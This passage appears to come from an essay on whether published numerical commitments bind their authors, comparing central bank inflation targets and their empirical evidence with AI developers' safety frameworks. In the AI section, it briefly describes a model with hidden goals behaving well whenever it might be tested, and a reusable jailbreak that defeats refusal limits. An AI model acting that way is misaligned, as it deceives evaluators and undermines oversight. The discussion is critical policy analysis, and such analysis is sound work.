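Patience can therefore replace verification. A bank with a β of 0.9 will keep its promise even if a breach has nine chances in ten of going unnoticed, because it would lose so much if it were caught. But even certain detection won't stop an impatient bank, with a β below 0.4, from breaking its promise. Canzoneri's false alarms would make matters worse, because a bank that expects to lose its reputation anyway has less reason to protect it.

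For AI developers, q is probably low for many commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers comply with their safety frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audits exist. Whether a developer keeps its commitments therefore depends heavily on its patience, β, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

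Competition is a reason to expect a low one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, and that when one developer weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following. Competition can also raise the gain from a breach. If the gain quadruples and the future loss doesn't grow, a developer with a β of 0.9 needs a q of about 0.3 instead of 0.07.

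One piece of evidence against this case is that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause suggests that the company looks beyond the next few months, but it is weaker evidence that a published number has force, because a company can choose to wait without having promised to. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and a legal requirement would still apply to a developer that was no longer willing.

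### The sceptics' case about AI developers

A promise that is easy to keep barely constrains even a patient developer. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises xAI's rule that a model may be released if it lies in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The limit is even looser than it sounds, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases and evaded or refused in the rest would pass. xAI's own Grok 2 would fail, though, because it lied in 63 percent of cases.

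AI Lab Watch's more serious complaint is that MASK measures the wrong thing. One test item casts the model as a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and has a tourist ask whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. MASK counts the model's answer as a lie if it differs from the one the model gives without the marketing role. This measures how readily a model will lie for an employer. AI Lab Watch worries about a model that has its own goals but behaves well whenever it might be under test, and such a model could get a perfect score.

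A similar problem affects xAI's promise that its models will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. AI Lab Watch thinks this is on the right track, but an average over a fixed set of questions is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could get. Somebody who finds one jailbreak that always works can reuse it and get answers close to 100 percent of the time.

Wording can also leave the decision to the developer. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined whether OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allowed, encouraged, requested or demanded various actions, and found that it did not demand the evaluation of any risk. OpenAI's leadership could reject its safety advisers' recommendations or decide without them, and the chief executive co-led the board committee that was supposed to oversee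 those decisions. Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework allowed him to release more dangerous models, especially if rivals did so.

This result follows partly from their method, because they treat the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could require anything. The objection about the power to override is harder to dismiss, because even an exact threshold can't bind someone who is free to set it aside.

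A developer may also judge for itself whether it has met a target. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for discovering weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company made the comparison itself and completed the goal on October 6, 2026. Anybody can check that this date was before the deadline, but deciding whether the company's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" takes judgement.

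### What a number makes visible

An advocate can accept most of these complaints and still prefer a number to vague wording. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists eight commitments that the US government obtained from AI companies in 2023. One includes a promise to prioritise progress on society's greatest challenges, and it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking it. In the model, such wording keeps q near zero because whoever made the promise can dispute any accusation. An exact limit raises q if somebody can see the result.

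That person could be an employee. The employees who run a test know the score, and if the limit is public, they can tell whether the company has broken its promise. For a developer with a β of 0.9, a one-in-ten chance that one of them will speak up is enough. A number also gives critics something definite to attack. Because xAI had published a figure of 50 percent, AI Lab Watch could argue that it was too high. It would have had much less to say about a promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low".

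But a developer that understands this has a reason to choose a loose limit or a convenient test, or to publish no number. According to AI Lab Watch, an earlier draft of xAI's framework included thresholds for its evaluations, but the company dropped them from the final version. By then, Grok 4 was scoring well above the draft's example thresholds for cyberattacks, although the draft had not made clear what should happen when a model crossed them.

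## The case that a number works only with institutions behind it

An employee or critic who spots a broken promise can't do much about it unless somebody has the power to respond. On the third view, a published number does little by itself, but it gives legislators, auditors and the public a definite standard to enforce.

The model of a broken promise shows what an institution can add. A bank with a β of 0.36 breaks its promise even when people are certain to notice, because it gains 1.33 now and loses only 1.13 later. If somebody also imposes a penalty F when the breach comes to light, the promise holds if

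1.33 ≤ q × (1.13 + F)

If every breach is detected, a penalty F of about 0.2 is enough. If people notice only half of all breaches, F has to be about 1.5, and if they notice one in ten, about 12. An institution can therefore discipline an impatient author, but it needs a much harsher penalty if its monitoring is poor.

### A penalty that rises with inflation

Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) treats the central banker as the government's employee and asks what pay would lead the banker to choose the best policy. In the standard one-period model, pay that depends only on inflation, and falls by the same amount for each extra percentage point, is enough.

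In the worked example, a bank that has promised zero inflation gains 2 per point from the first bit of surprise inflation (w × k, or 0.5 × 4), while the inflation itself does almost no harm at first. A penalty of 2 per point cancels this gain. The bank's best choice is then πᵉ/3 instead of (4 + πᵉ)/3. If people expect 2 percent inflation, it chooses 0.67, and if they expect 0.67, it chooses 0.22, and so on until inflation settles at zero. A penalty of 1 per point would leave inflation at 1 percent, and a penalty of 3 would make prices fall by 1 percent a year.

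A fixed rule of zero inflation would also remove the excess, but it would stop the bank from responding to shocks. Suppose a shock raises or lowers output by 3, with equal probability, after people have formed their expectations, and the bank sees the shock before acting.

| Arrangement | Inflation after bad shock | Output after bad shock | Inflation after good shock | Output after good shock | Average loss to society |
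|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, no penalty | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Fixed rule of zero | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6.25 |
| Penalty of 2 per point | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 5.5 |

The penalty lowers inflation by two points whatever the shock, and the bank still cushions output exactly as before. The bank pays 2 after a bad shock and receives 2 after a good one, so on average the contract costs it nothing.

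The contract works only if the bank otherwise weighs output against inflation as society does. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, warns that a bank that cares only about inflation would respond badly to shocks. The contract should adjust the bank's priorities at the margin rather than replace them with a single goal.

Svensson (1997), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that an inflation target can do the same job as the contract, as long as output shocks don't persist. The government sets the target at the best inflation rate minus the expected excess, which is −2 percent in the example. The bank's inflation loss becomes ½(π + 2)² = ½π² + 2π + 2, which is the old loss plus a penalty of 2 per point of inflation and a constant. The bank then produces zero inflation on average, so an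 outsider who compared results with the target would think the bank was failing, even though the policy was working as intended.

### Who would impose the penalty?

McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that a contract between the government and the central bank only moves the time-inconsistency problem from the bank to the government. Once workers have signed their wage contracts, the government also gains from surprise inflation, so it has little reason to punish the bank for causing it.

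Walsh replies that it is usually harder for a government to change an institution than a policy, especially if the change needs a supermajority or has to be announced. A threat to dismiss the governor can also be credible if other candidates are available, even if the government privately welcomes the extra output. This doesn't fully answer McCallum, since a determined government can still change the law, but it does make the temptation harder to act on.

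New Zealand came close to such a contract. In *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, Walsh (1995) interprets the Act as a dismissal rule. The ideal rule would remove the governor whenever inflation passed a critical level, which would depend on supply shocks and errors in the price index. Walsh finds that the Act has essentially this structure, but that the government has a reason to set the critical level too high because it can renegotiate the target. The arrangement should therefore reduce excess inflation without eliminating it.

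The right penalty can also change. In slides for a conference at Sweden's central bank, Walsh (2024) considered an economy where interest rates sometimes reach zero and its central bank can't cut them further. If this happens often, the best contract may have to reward the central bank for higher inflation in normal times. A legislature that had written the old penalty into law would then be enforcing the wrong policy.

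### A cap, and how tight to make it

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank that has information about the economy that nobody else has. A strict rule would waste this information, but a bank with complete freedom could keep claiming that conditions justified a stimulus. They found that the best solution is to cap inflation and let the bank do as it likes below the cap.

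An invented example illustrates their benchmark model. The ideal inflation rate depends on conditions that only the bank can see, and is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2 percent. Without a cap, the bank exceeds the ideal rate by a constant amount, which measures how severe the time-inconsistency problem is.

| Excess inflation without a cap | Best cap | How often the cap binds |
|---|---|---|
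| 0 | 2 percent | Never |
| 0.625 points | 1.5 percent | A quarter of the time |
| 1.5 points | 1 percent | Half of the time |
| 2.625 points | 0.5 percent | Three-quarters of the time |
| 4 points or more | 0 percent | Always |

As the temptation grows, the cap falls and the bank loses discretion, until in the last row its private knowledge no longer affects policy. The cap sometimes stops the bank from doing what conditions justify, but society accepts this because the cap restrains the bank the rest of the time.

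A more elaborate rule might tighten next year's cap after a year of high inflation. Athey and colleagues show that, under fairly standard assumptions about how the bank's information is distributed, this would only do harm. In their model the bank wants what society wants, so punishing the bank later also hurts society, whereas an employer who fines an employee keeps the money. If the public later gets a good indication of what the bank knew, the result can fail, and a rule that takes account of past conduct may do better.

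Athey and colleagues assume that society legislates the cap and that the bank obeys it. Their argument is about how strict an enforceable cap should be, and doesn't show that a bank would obey a cap it had only announced. They also point out that contracts like Walsh's are "at best, rarely used", although in theory such a contract would remove the incentive problem that a cap is meant to solve.

### Seeing what the bank did

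Faust and Svensson (2001), in *Transparency and Credibility*, found that a central bank tends to behave worse when everybody can see its goals. Their model extends Cukierman and Meltzer's, in which people cannot tell a change in the bank's priorities from an accidental error. In Faust and Svensson's version, the hidden priority is the level of employment the bank wants.

Better information about the errors makes the bank's reputation more sensitive to what it does. As a made-up example, suppose people consider intentions and errors equally variable, so they blame intention for half of any surprise. If the bank has to disclose enough to remove three-quarters of the variance due to error, they will blame intention for 80 percent. Surprise inflation now damages the bank's reputation more, so the bank creates less of it. Faust and Svensson find that this transparency is generally good for society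 but often not for the bank, which gives the bank a reason to resist it.

But if people can observe the bank's goals directly, they don't need to infer them from inflation. An inflation surprise then does no further damage to the bank's reputation, and this leads to the worst outcome Faust and Svensson consider.

Frankel and Kartik (2015), in *What Kind of Transparency?*, give a simpler version of the argument. People see the bank loosen policy and have to decide whether economic conditions require this or the bank is willing to accept more inflation. If they are sure of its goals, they attribute the move entirely to conditions and don't raise their inflation expectations, which is exactly when a surprise is most tempting. In their model, inflation exceeds the bank's own target by

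γ × (uncertainty about conditions) / (uncertainty about conditions + uncertainty about goals)

where γ is the value of extra output and each uncertainty is a variance. If γ is 2 and people know the goals but not the conditions, the excess is 2 points. It is 1 point if they are equally unsure of both, and zero if they know the conditions. So it helps to reveal how policy works, while revealing goals may not.

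Frankel and Kartik also see a drawback in well-anchored expectations, because the bank faces milder consequences for surprising people when new information hardly changes what they expect. But they recommend obscurity about goals only as a second-best solution, partly because it makes inflation harder to predict. If a contract or other arrangement could hold the bank to its preferred policy, obscurity would have no benefit.

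Published targets still have a use, because people can learn from them what the bank says it wants. But people must judge from the bank's conduct whether it really wants this, and the bank may not want to provide the information they need about that conduct.

### Three conditions

If this view is right, a number should work where three conditions hold and do little where they don't.

Whoever sets a target needs credibility earned by past conduct. In the worked model without a penalty, a central bank facing expectations of 3 percent inflation chooses 2.33 percent, while one facing expectations of 1 percent chooses 1.67 percent. The distrusted bank has higher inflation and also loses output, because inflation is still lower than people expected. Faust and Svensson find the same pattern. A target-setter that starts without credibility therefore has to accept losses to gain it. Evidence of credibility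 would be a case in which the target-setter kept a comparable commitment even though it would have gained by breaking it. Meeting an inflation target while inflation was falling everywhere doesn't count, and neither does keeping to a safety limit that no model came near.

A person or body that the author can't dismiss or overrule also has to measure the result and publish it, even if it is embarrassing. Walsh argues that making a central bank justify its policies in public achieves little unless its objective refers to a specific price index. New Zealand's agreement used the consumer price index, which came from the Department of Statistics rather than the Reserve Bank. For any other number, one can ask who measures the result, who appoints and pays them, and whether the author could have stopped them from publishing a bad one. A developer that runs its own test doesn't meet this condition,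 even if it reports the score honestly.

Finally, any escape clauses must be stated beforehand and costly to use. A promise with no exceptions is as hard to believe as the fixed rules that King rejected. But if the bank can invoke an exception freely, it will do so whenever surprise inflation is tempting, and people will expect this. New Zealand's agreement listed its exceptions:

- changes in the prices of the country's exports and imports
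- changes in indirect taxes
- natural disasters or a major loss of livestock to disease
- price rises caused by government levies.

The governor could not cause any of these events, and outsiders could confirm that they had happened. Using an exception may require little of a central bank. Athey and colleagues suggest that a bank with no special knowledge could follow a simple rule and depart from it substantially only if it explained why.

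Revising the number needs a similar safeguard. Clayton and Schaab (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, let a central bank change its own target as long as it does so one period in advance. The bank incurs a penalty for each point of inflation above the target. They suggest scrutiny by legislators, damage to reputation and dismissal as real-world equivalents. A bank that could raise the target after seeing the inflation figures could always avoid the penalty. Even with advance notice, the bank might want to understate its inflation forecast so that firms expect less inflation. But a lower forecast also lowers next period's target, which raises the bank's expected penalty, and in their model the two effects cancel exactly.

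A reader can judge an escape clause or a revision by whether its author wrote it before the event, whether an outsider could confirm that the stated conditions had arisen, and what the author had to do or give up.

### The parallel view about AI developers

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund come close to this position in GovAI's commentary on Anthropic's 2026 policy. They welcome the policy's regular risk reports and dated safety goals, but object that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. A third party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but Anthropic must get independent review of a risk report only if it has cut the report significantly and the model passes a very high bar for capability.

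Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations exist to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them, for instance by committing in advance to work with them. This is the usual argument for outside audits, and it corresponds to the second condition. Williams and Freund would also like Anthropic to promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

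Williams and Freund's opinion of Anthropic's earlier promise to pause shows how this view differs from the other two. They already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they point out that an escape clause in a footnote had always made the promise conditional. They still regretted losing it because, while it stood, releasing a model without adequate protections would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. A promise can thus be useful to other institutions even if the company that made it is unlikely to keep it. They nevertheless prefer a policy with openly stated limits to a stricter one that the company wouldn't follow.

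Williams and Freund list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as laws built on the developers' own frameworks. They note that Anthropic's voluntary risk reports contain broadly what SB 53 already expects companies to provide every quarter. If a law makes a developer follow its published framework, the developer can no longer simply set it aside.

A developer whose own framework becomes enforceable still writes the number and has a new reason to make it loose, whereas in Athey and colleagues' model society chooses the cap. Walsh saw a related danger in letting a central bank choose its own objective. In one of his models, the bank ignores unemployment, however much the public cares about it. He concluded that the government should have a say in short-run targets and that any changes to them should be public.

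### What each view predicts

Kuttner and Posen turned a similar disagreement into testable predictions by working out what each of five interpretations of inflation targeting implied for New Zealand, Canada and Britain. If targets work by building trust, shocks to inflation should fade faster in all three countries after adoption. If they work as strict contracts, this should happen only in New Zealand, which had an explicit punishment. If they are the cheap talk of a weak central bank, shocks should last longer and long-term interest rates should react to them more strongly.

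The three views of published numbers can be set against each other in the same way.

| | The number binds its author | The number is only talk | The number needs institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation after adoption | Falls further than in similar countries without a target | Falls no further than in similar countries | Falls further mainly where the three conditions hold |
| Expectations on announcement | Move towards the target at once | Move only when inflation does | Move at once only if the author has earned credibility |
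| Conduct when the number starts to bind | The author accepts the cost and complies | The author breaks, reinterprets or drops the number | The author complies if others would detect and punish a breach |
| Effect of adding a monitor | Small, because the author already complies | The same with or without a published number | Large, and larger when there is a number to check |

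## Did inflation targets change inflation and central bank behaviour?

If published targets constrain those who set them, inflation should fall further in countries that adopt a target than in similar countries that don't. *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Ball and Sheridan, 2004) is the best-known test of this. It covers twenty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and excludes members that had no currency of their own or had recently had inflation above 20 percent. Australia, Canada, Finland, New Zealand, Spain, Sweden and Britain began targeting inflation between 1990 and 1995. The other thirteen, including the United States, Japan and Germany, did not.

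For each targeter, Ball and Sheridan compared the years from 1985 until the target took effect with the years from then until 2001 (or 1998 for countries that joined the euro). They dated each target from the first full quarter to which an already announced number applied, because an unannounced target can't influence expectations. For most of the non-targeters they used the same end dates, and they split the data in the third quarter of 1993, the average starting date among the targeters.

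Average inflation fell from 5.84 to 1.88 percent in the targeting countries and from 3.72 to 1.95 percent in the others. The fall was therefore 2.19 percentage points larger in the targeting countries, with a standard error of 0.88. (The standard error measures how far chance could shift the estimate. As a rough rule, an estimate less than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.) At first sight, targets made a large difference to inflation.

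### Regression to the mean

The countries that adopted targets started with higher inflation, and Ball and Sheridan argue that this accounts for most of their larger improvement. Unusually bad results tend to improve even without intervention, because they are partly due to bad luck, which seldom lasts.

Suppose underlying inflation is 4 percent everywhere in the first period and 2 percent everywhere in the second. In the first period, luck adds 2 points in half of the countries and subtracts 2 in the rest. The unlucky countries go from 6 percent to 2, while the lucky ones stay at 2. If only the unlucky countries adopt targets, their inflation will fall by 4 points more than inflation in the others, even though the targets had no effect.

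Ball and Sheridan illustrate this with an example from baseball. A crackpot consultant tells hitters that they will do better if they sleep next to their bats. Those batting .300, which is very good, laugh at him, but those batting .220 are desperate enough to try it. Part of the weak hitters' poor record was bad luck, so they then improve more than the strong ones, and the consultant claims that his method works.

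To correct for this, Ball and Sheridan compared targeters with non-targeters that had started from similar inflation. Their estimated equation is

change in inflation = 1.12 − 0.78 × starting inflation − 0.55 (targeters only)

Targeters started with higher inflation, and controlling for this reduces the estimated effect of targeting on the fall in inflation from 2.19 percentage points to 0.55, with a standard error of 0.35. Whether a country had a target explains only about a fifth of the variation in how far inflation fell, and adding its starting inflation raises this to nine-tenths.

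New Zealand and Portugal had similar inflation before the 1990s reforms. It then fell from 10.23 to 1.94 percent in New Zealand, which adopted a target, and from 10.64 to 3.54 percent in Portugal, which did not. The equation predicts 3.46 percent for Portugal, almost exactly what happened. For New Zealand it predicts 3.37 percent without a target and 2.82 percent with one, so inflation there fell below both predictions. But the equation predicts most of New Zealand's fall of more than 8 points from its initial inflation alone.

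The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only twenty countries. It is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 1.3 points to an increase of 0.2, and a central bank would welcome a reduction of one point. Ball and Sheridan therefore did not find an effect, but they did not rule one out. Anyone comparing AI developers with and without numerical commitments would face the same selection problem, since developers choose whether to make them.

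### Other outcomes, including interest rates

Ball and Sheridan repeated the exercise for other measures of economic performance. The last two columns of the table give the effect of targeting before and after the correction for starting levels, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure | Targeters, before and after | Others, before and after | Apparent effect | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
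| Average inflation (percent) | 5.84, 1.88 | 3.72, 1.95 | −2.19 (0.88) | −0.55 (0.35) |
| Variability of inflation | 3.28, 1.68 | 2.02, 1.20 | −0.78 (0.58) | +0.31 (0.27) |
| Variability of output growth | 2.73, 1.45 | 1.67, 1.01 | −0.64 (0.41) | +0.30 (0.28) |
| Long-term interest rate (percent) | 11.63, 6.88 | 9.71, 6.14 | −1.18 (1.24) | +0.20 (0.45) |
| Variability of short-term interest rates | 2.92, 1.49 | 1.79, 1.39 | −1.04 (0.39) | −0.13 (0.28) |
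| Response of forecasts to past inflation | 0.71, 0.43 | 0.71, 0.66 | −0.13 (0.14) | Not estimated |

The long-term rate is the yield on ten-year government bonds. Investors should accept a lower yield if they expect lower inflation or are more certain about it, so a credible target should reduce yields. Yields fell more in the targeting countries, but again they had started higher.

Short-term interest rates come closest to direct evidence of central bank behaviour in the study, because central banks control them. If targeters had begun to react more forcefully to inflation, their rates should have become more variable relative to those elsewhere. Ball and Sheridan found no such increase once they allowed for starting levels and dropped the three quarters around the European currency crisis of 1992–93. They call this a crude measure, and it could miss a real change, since a bank that reacts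 twice as strongly to shocks half as large will move its rate just as much as before.

The last row of the table shows how the OECD's inflation forecasts responded to current inflation. Before targeting, one extra point of inflation this year raised the forecast for next year by 0.71 points in both groups. This response fell to 0.43 among targeters and 0.66 among the rest. The larger fall among targeters is weak evidence of better anchoring, because the estimates for individual countries are so noisy that the difference could be chance. Forecasts for one year ahead are also a poor test of anchoring, which concerns the long run.

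Inflation became less persistent both in countries that adopted targets and in those that did not. From 1960 until targeting began, a one-point shock to inflation added more than 0.4 points to inflation in the next quarter and then faded slowly. Afterwards it added about 0.2 points and disappeared within a few quarters. The change was much the same in both groups, so the fall in persistence in Britain or New Zealand is not enough on its own to credit the target.

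Ball and Sheridan suggest that targeters and non-targeters may have been following similar policies. Observers had already called the United States a "covert inflation targeter", meaning that the Federal Reserve behaved as though it had a target but had not announced one. If so, a bank that already behaved this way had little to gain from announcing a target. But Ball and Sheridan add that the 1990s were calm, and that targets might still help in the face of shocks as large as those of the 1970s or strong political pressure for inflation.

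### What the comparison could miss

Mark Gertler, an economist at New York University, agreed in a comment published with the paper that the earlier evidence for targeting was unreliable, but he didn't think Ball and Sheridan had shown that targeting was irrelevant. High inflation may have led countries to adopt targets, and the targets may then have brought inflation down. In that case starting inflation would still predict the improvement, and the equation would wrongly attribute the targets' effect to starting inflation.

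Portugal and Italy had high inflation and adopted no target, while Canada and Finland adopted one with inflation only a little above 4 percent. Without such cases, no statistical method could separate the effect of a target from the effect of starting with high inflation, but there are few of them to base a conclusion on. Laurence Ball replied in the conference discussion that he saw no evidence that targets had helped the high-inflation countries in particular.

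Gertler's other objection was that many of the non-targeters behaved like targeters. He went through the thirteen:

- Eight belonged to Europe's monetary union, whose policy he considered very close in spirit to inflation targeting.
- Denmark followed a similar policy to these eight, and Switzerland combined goals for inflation and the money supply.
- The United States had an implicit target.
- Japan's inflation had arguably fallen too far, so a target there would have meant a smaller drop.

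That left Norway, which may have gained the benefits of inflation targeting by keeping its currency stable against that of Sweden, which had a target. Gertler joked that the study was really a comparison between Norway and Sweden.

Ball and Sheridan had partly anticipated this. Leaving out all the euro countries, with or without targets, did not notably change their results, although it left only five countries in each group. Frederic Mishkin, who was at the conference, thought the problem was more fundamental, because countries that had tied their currencies to Germany's for decades were not independent evidence of what happens without a target.

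This changes how to interpret the comparison between New Zealand and Portugal. Portugal had no inflation target, but it was trying to qualify for the euro, a demanding commitment that required it to hold down inflation and keep its exchange rate stable. The comparison therefore tests whether an inflation target did better than the alternatives that serious governments were using at the time. It provides much less evidence about how a country with no commitment at all would have fared.

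Geraats (2012), in *The Effect of Inflation Targeting*, criticises the correction. In her simplest example, inflation in one period does not predict random shocks in the next. Targeters lower their average inflation from 4 to 2 percent, while non-targeters have 2 percent throughout. Ball and Sheridan's equation then gives an effect of zero, because it effectively compares the two groups' inflation after adoption, which is 2 percent in both. It would show that targeting reduced inflation only if targeters ended with lower inflation than non-targeters.

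She then simulated a more realistic case many thousands of times, with ten targeters and ten non-targeters. Targeters again cut average inflation from 4 to 2 percent and eliminated the effects of earlier shocks, while shocks in the other countries had permanent effects. Ball and Sheridan's method estimated an average effect of only 1 percentage point instead of the true 2, and in 63 percent of the simulations it found no statistically significant effect. With larger shocks, that share rose to 73 percent. The simple comparison without the correction gave the right estimate on average, and with the smaller shocks it detected the effect every time.

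These simulations assume that the targeters' high inflation had lasting causes, such as weak institutions, and would have continued without a target. If the cause was bad luck, the simple comparison is misleading, rather than the correction. Geraats thinks lasting causes are more likely, because Ball and Sheridan averaged inflation over at least five years, and inflation that stays high for that long is probably not just bad luck. In another simulation, countries adopted targets after a run of bad shocks, which is closer to the situation the correction was meant for. The correction missed the effect in 93 percent of those runs, and the simple comparison in 75 percent.

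Geraats argues persuasively that the method would often miss a real effect. But in her first simulations, non-targeters' average inflation stays the same, whereas in reality it fell too, and by more in countries where it had been higher. That may have been luck, or governments with high inflation may have grown tired of it and acted, whether by adopting a target or in some other way. In either case, the extra 2.19 points are not a good estimate of the target's own effect.

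Donald Kohn made a similar point at the same conference. Countries often made the central bank more independent at about the time they adopted a target, so even a clear improvement might have resulted more from that independence than from the target.

### How quickly shocks fade

Levin, Natalucci and Piger (2004), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Inflation Targeting*, found clearer differences in the persistence of inflation. They compared five targeters with seven other rich countries, plus the euro area as a whole, between 1994 and 2003. They examined both total inflation and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices.

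In the targeting countries, almost half of a shock to core inflation had worn off after one quarter, and 90 percent after a year. In the other countries, half of the shock took a year to wear off and 90 percent took nearly three years. On a scale where 0 means shocks vanish at once and 1 means they last forever, Sweden scored 0.16, New Zealand 0.24, Canada 0.27 and Britain 0.33, while the euro area scored 0.84 and the United States 1.04. Australia, a targeter, was an exception at 0.70, and so was the Netherlands, a non-targeter, at 0.39.

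For total inflation, targeters and non-targeters looked nearly identical, as Ball and Sheridan had found. Levin and colleagues attribute this partly to Denmark, where a quarter of high inflation tended to be followed by a quarter of low inflation, which pulled down the average for non-targeters. Without Denmark, a gap between the groups reappears.

A central bank can make shocks fade faster by reacting harshly to them, but this makes output swing more. Levin and colleagues saw no sign of this, since output growth was about as variable in the targeting countries as elsewhere. But core inflation was more variable in each of the five targeting countries than in the United States, Japan, Denmark or the euro area, apparently because the targeters faced larger shocks. The data also start in 1994, after most of the targets were in place, so the study shows that core inflation was less persistent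 in the targeting countries, but not that it had fallen further than in other countries.

Economists often build inflation persistence into their models by assuming that firms automatically raise prices in line with past inflation. In *Investigating Inflation Persistence Across Monetary Regimes*, Benati (2008) estimated how much of this behaviour was needed to fit the data, and found little or none in Britain, Canada, Sweden and New Zealand under inflation targeting. He got similar results for the euro area after monetary union and for Switzerland under the policy it has followed since about 2000. His earlier working paper adds the United States, Britain and Sweden under the gold standard, when governments had no inflation target but promised to exchange their currency for a fixed weight of gold.

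These cases share a clear and stable commitment that fixes the long-run value of money. An inflation target can provide one, but so can a gold parity or a common currency with a central bank devoted to price stability. This fits Ball and Sheridan's results. If many of their non-targeters had another commitment of this kind, persistence should have fallen in both groups, as it did.

### How three central banks behaved

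Kuttner and Posen looked more closely at how central banks behaved in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Besides the three interpretations of targeting already described (building trust, a strict contract and the cheap talk of a weak bank), they considered two in which the bank becomes tougher on inflation. In "chatty conservatism", the bank cares more about inflation than before, and its reports and forecasts are just for show. In "inflation-only targeting", it stops caring about output altogether.

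Interest rates help tell these apart. A bank that has become tougher raises its short-term rate more sharply when inflation is unexpectedly high, whereas one that has gained the public's trust can react mildly because people don't expect the inflation to last. For the same reason, long-term rates hardly move in the second case.

Kuttner and Posen used a statistical model that predicts inflation, unemployment and two interest rates from their recent values. They treated the part of inflation the model did not predict as a surprise and traced how interest rates responded. The table gives the approximate response, in percentage points, to a one-point surprise. The New Zealand figures come from quarterly rather than monthly data, so they can be compared with each other but not with the figures for the other two countries.

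| | Britain | Canada | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation before target | 4.5 percent | 3.8 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Average inflation after target | 2.7 percent | 1.3 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Short-term rate's response before | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Short-term rate's response after | 0.03 | About zero | Nearly 0.70 |
| Long-term rate's response before | 0.07 | 0.05 | Small |
| Long-term rate's response after | 0.03 | About zero | Nearly four times larger, but very imprecise |

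In Britain and Canada, both rates reacted less than before, which fits the idea that each central bank had built trust. Britain is the cleaner case, because changes to the Bank of England's mandate, independence and leadership came after the target. In Canada, inflation could not be predicted from its own past even before the target was introduced in 1991. Kuttner and Posen suggest that Canadian policy may have changed before the target, with the appointment of John Crow as governor or his 1988 lecture declaring price stability the bank's only long-run goal.

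New Zealand's central bank seems to have become tougher. Kuttner and Posen suspect that a low, narrow target range and the threat of dismissal made it more rigid than anyone had intended, in a small economy exposed to foreign shocks. They reject the strict-contract interpretation, because shocks didn't fade noticeably faster there than in Britain, which had no such threat. This is evidence against the claim that a target needs a formal penalty, but not against the claim that it needs other institutional support, since Britain had an independent statistics office and a finance minister who set the target.

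They also reject cheap talk in all three countries, but this is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it appears. The version they tested predicts more persistent inflation after adoption, which a sceptic who thinks only that the announcement made no difference would not expect.

That milder sceptic could also point out that Kuttner and Posen had no comparison group, and that inflation and interest rates calmed down in many countries without targets during the same years. If the surprises of the 1990s were smaller or more short-lived for some other reason, a sensible central bank would have reacted less to them, with or without a target. Several estimates are also imprecise, and a formal test couldn't rule out that Britain's interest rates responded in the same way before and after 1992. The study is therefore better evidence of what kind of change took place than of the target having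 caused it.

### Evidence from more countries and later years

Ball and Sheridan wrote that somebody repeating their study in twenty-five or fifty years might find ample evidence that targeting helps. Bhalla, Bhasin and Loungani (2023) repeated it nineteen years later in *Macro Effects of Formal Adoption of Inflation Targeting*, using data up to 2019 and many more countries.

All eleven countries that adopted targets before 2000 had lower inflation in the three years after adoption than in the three years before. The same was true of only eleven of the twenty later adopters with usable data. This is a rough measure, since many of the later adopters had already brought inflation down and had less to gain. Japan also counts as a failure by this measure because its inflation rose from −0.3 to 1.1 percent after 2013, although it was trying to end deflation.

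In 23 advanced economies, the corrected effect of targeting was zero, with a standard error of 0.27. This estimate is more precise than the original and makes a large average effect in advanced economies look unlikely, unless Geraats is right about the method. In 101 emerging and developing economies, inflation fell by 4.75 points more in countries with targets, but the difference shrank to 0.78 points, with a standard error of 0.79, after allowing for starting inflation.

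Bhalla and colleagues found more support for targeting in one check, when they reran the original comparison of twenty countries with annual instead of quarterly data. The corrected effect was a statistically significant reduction of 1.14 points, twice Ball and Sheridan's figure. The correction still halved the apparent effect, but a result that depends on whether the data are annual or quarterly shouldn't settle much.

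Averages can hide successes, so Bhalla and colleagues also examined adopters one by one. They compared each adopter with a combination of countries without targets, weighted so that its inflation before adoption resembled the adopter's. Any gap after adoption is an estimate of the target's effect. They summarise the result as significant gains in about a third of cases, and *Macroeconomic effects of formal adoption of inflation targeting*, the journal version by Bhalla, Bhasin and Loungani, gives the same figure.

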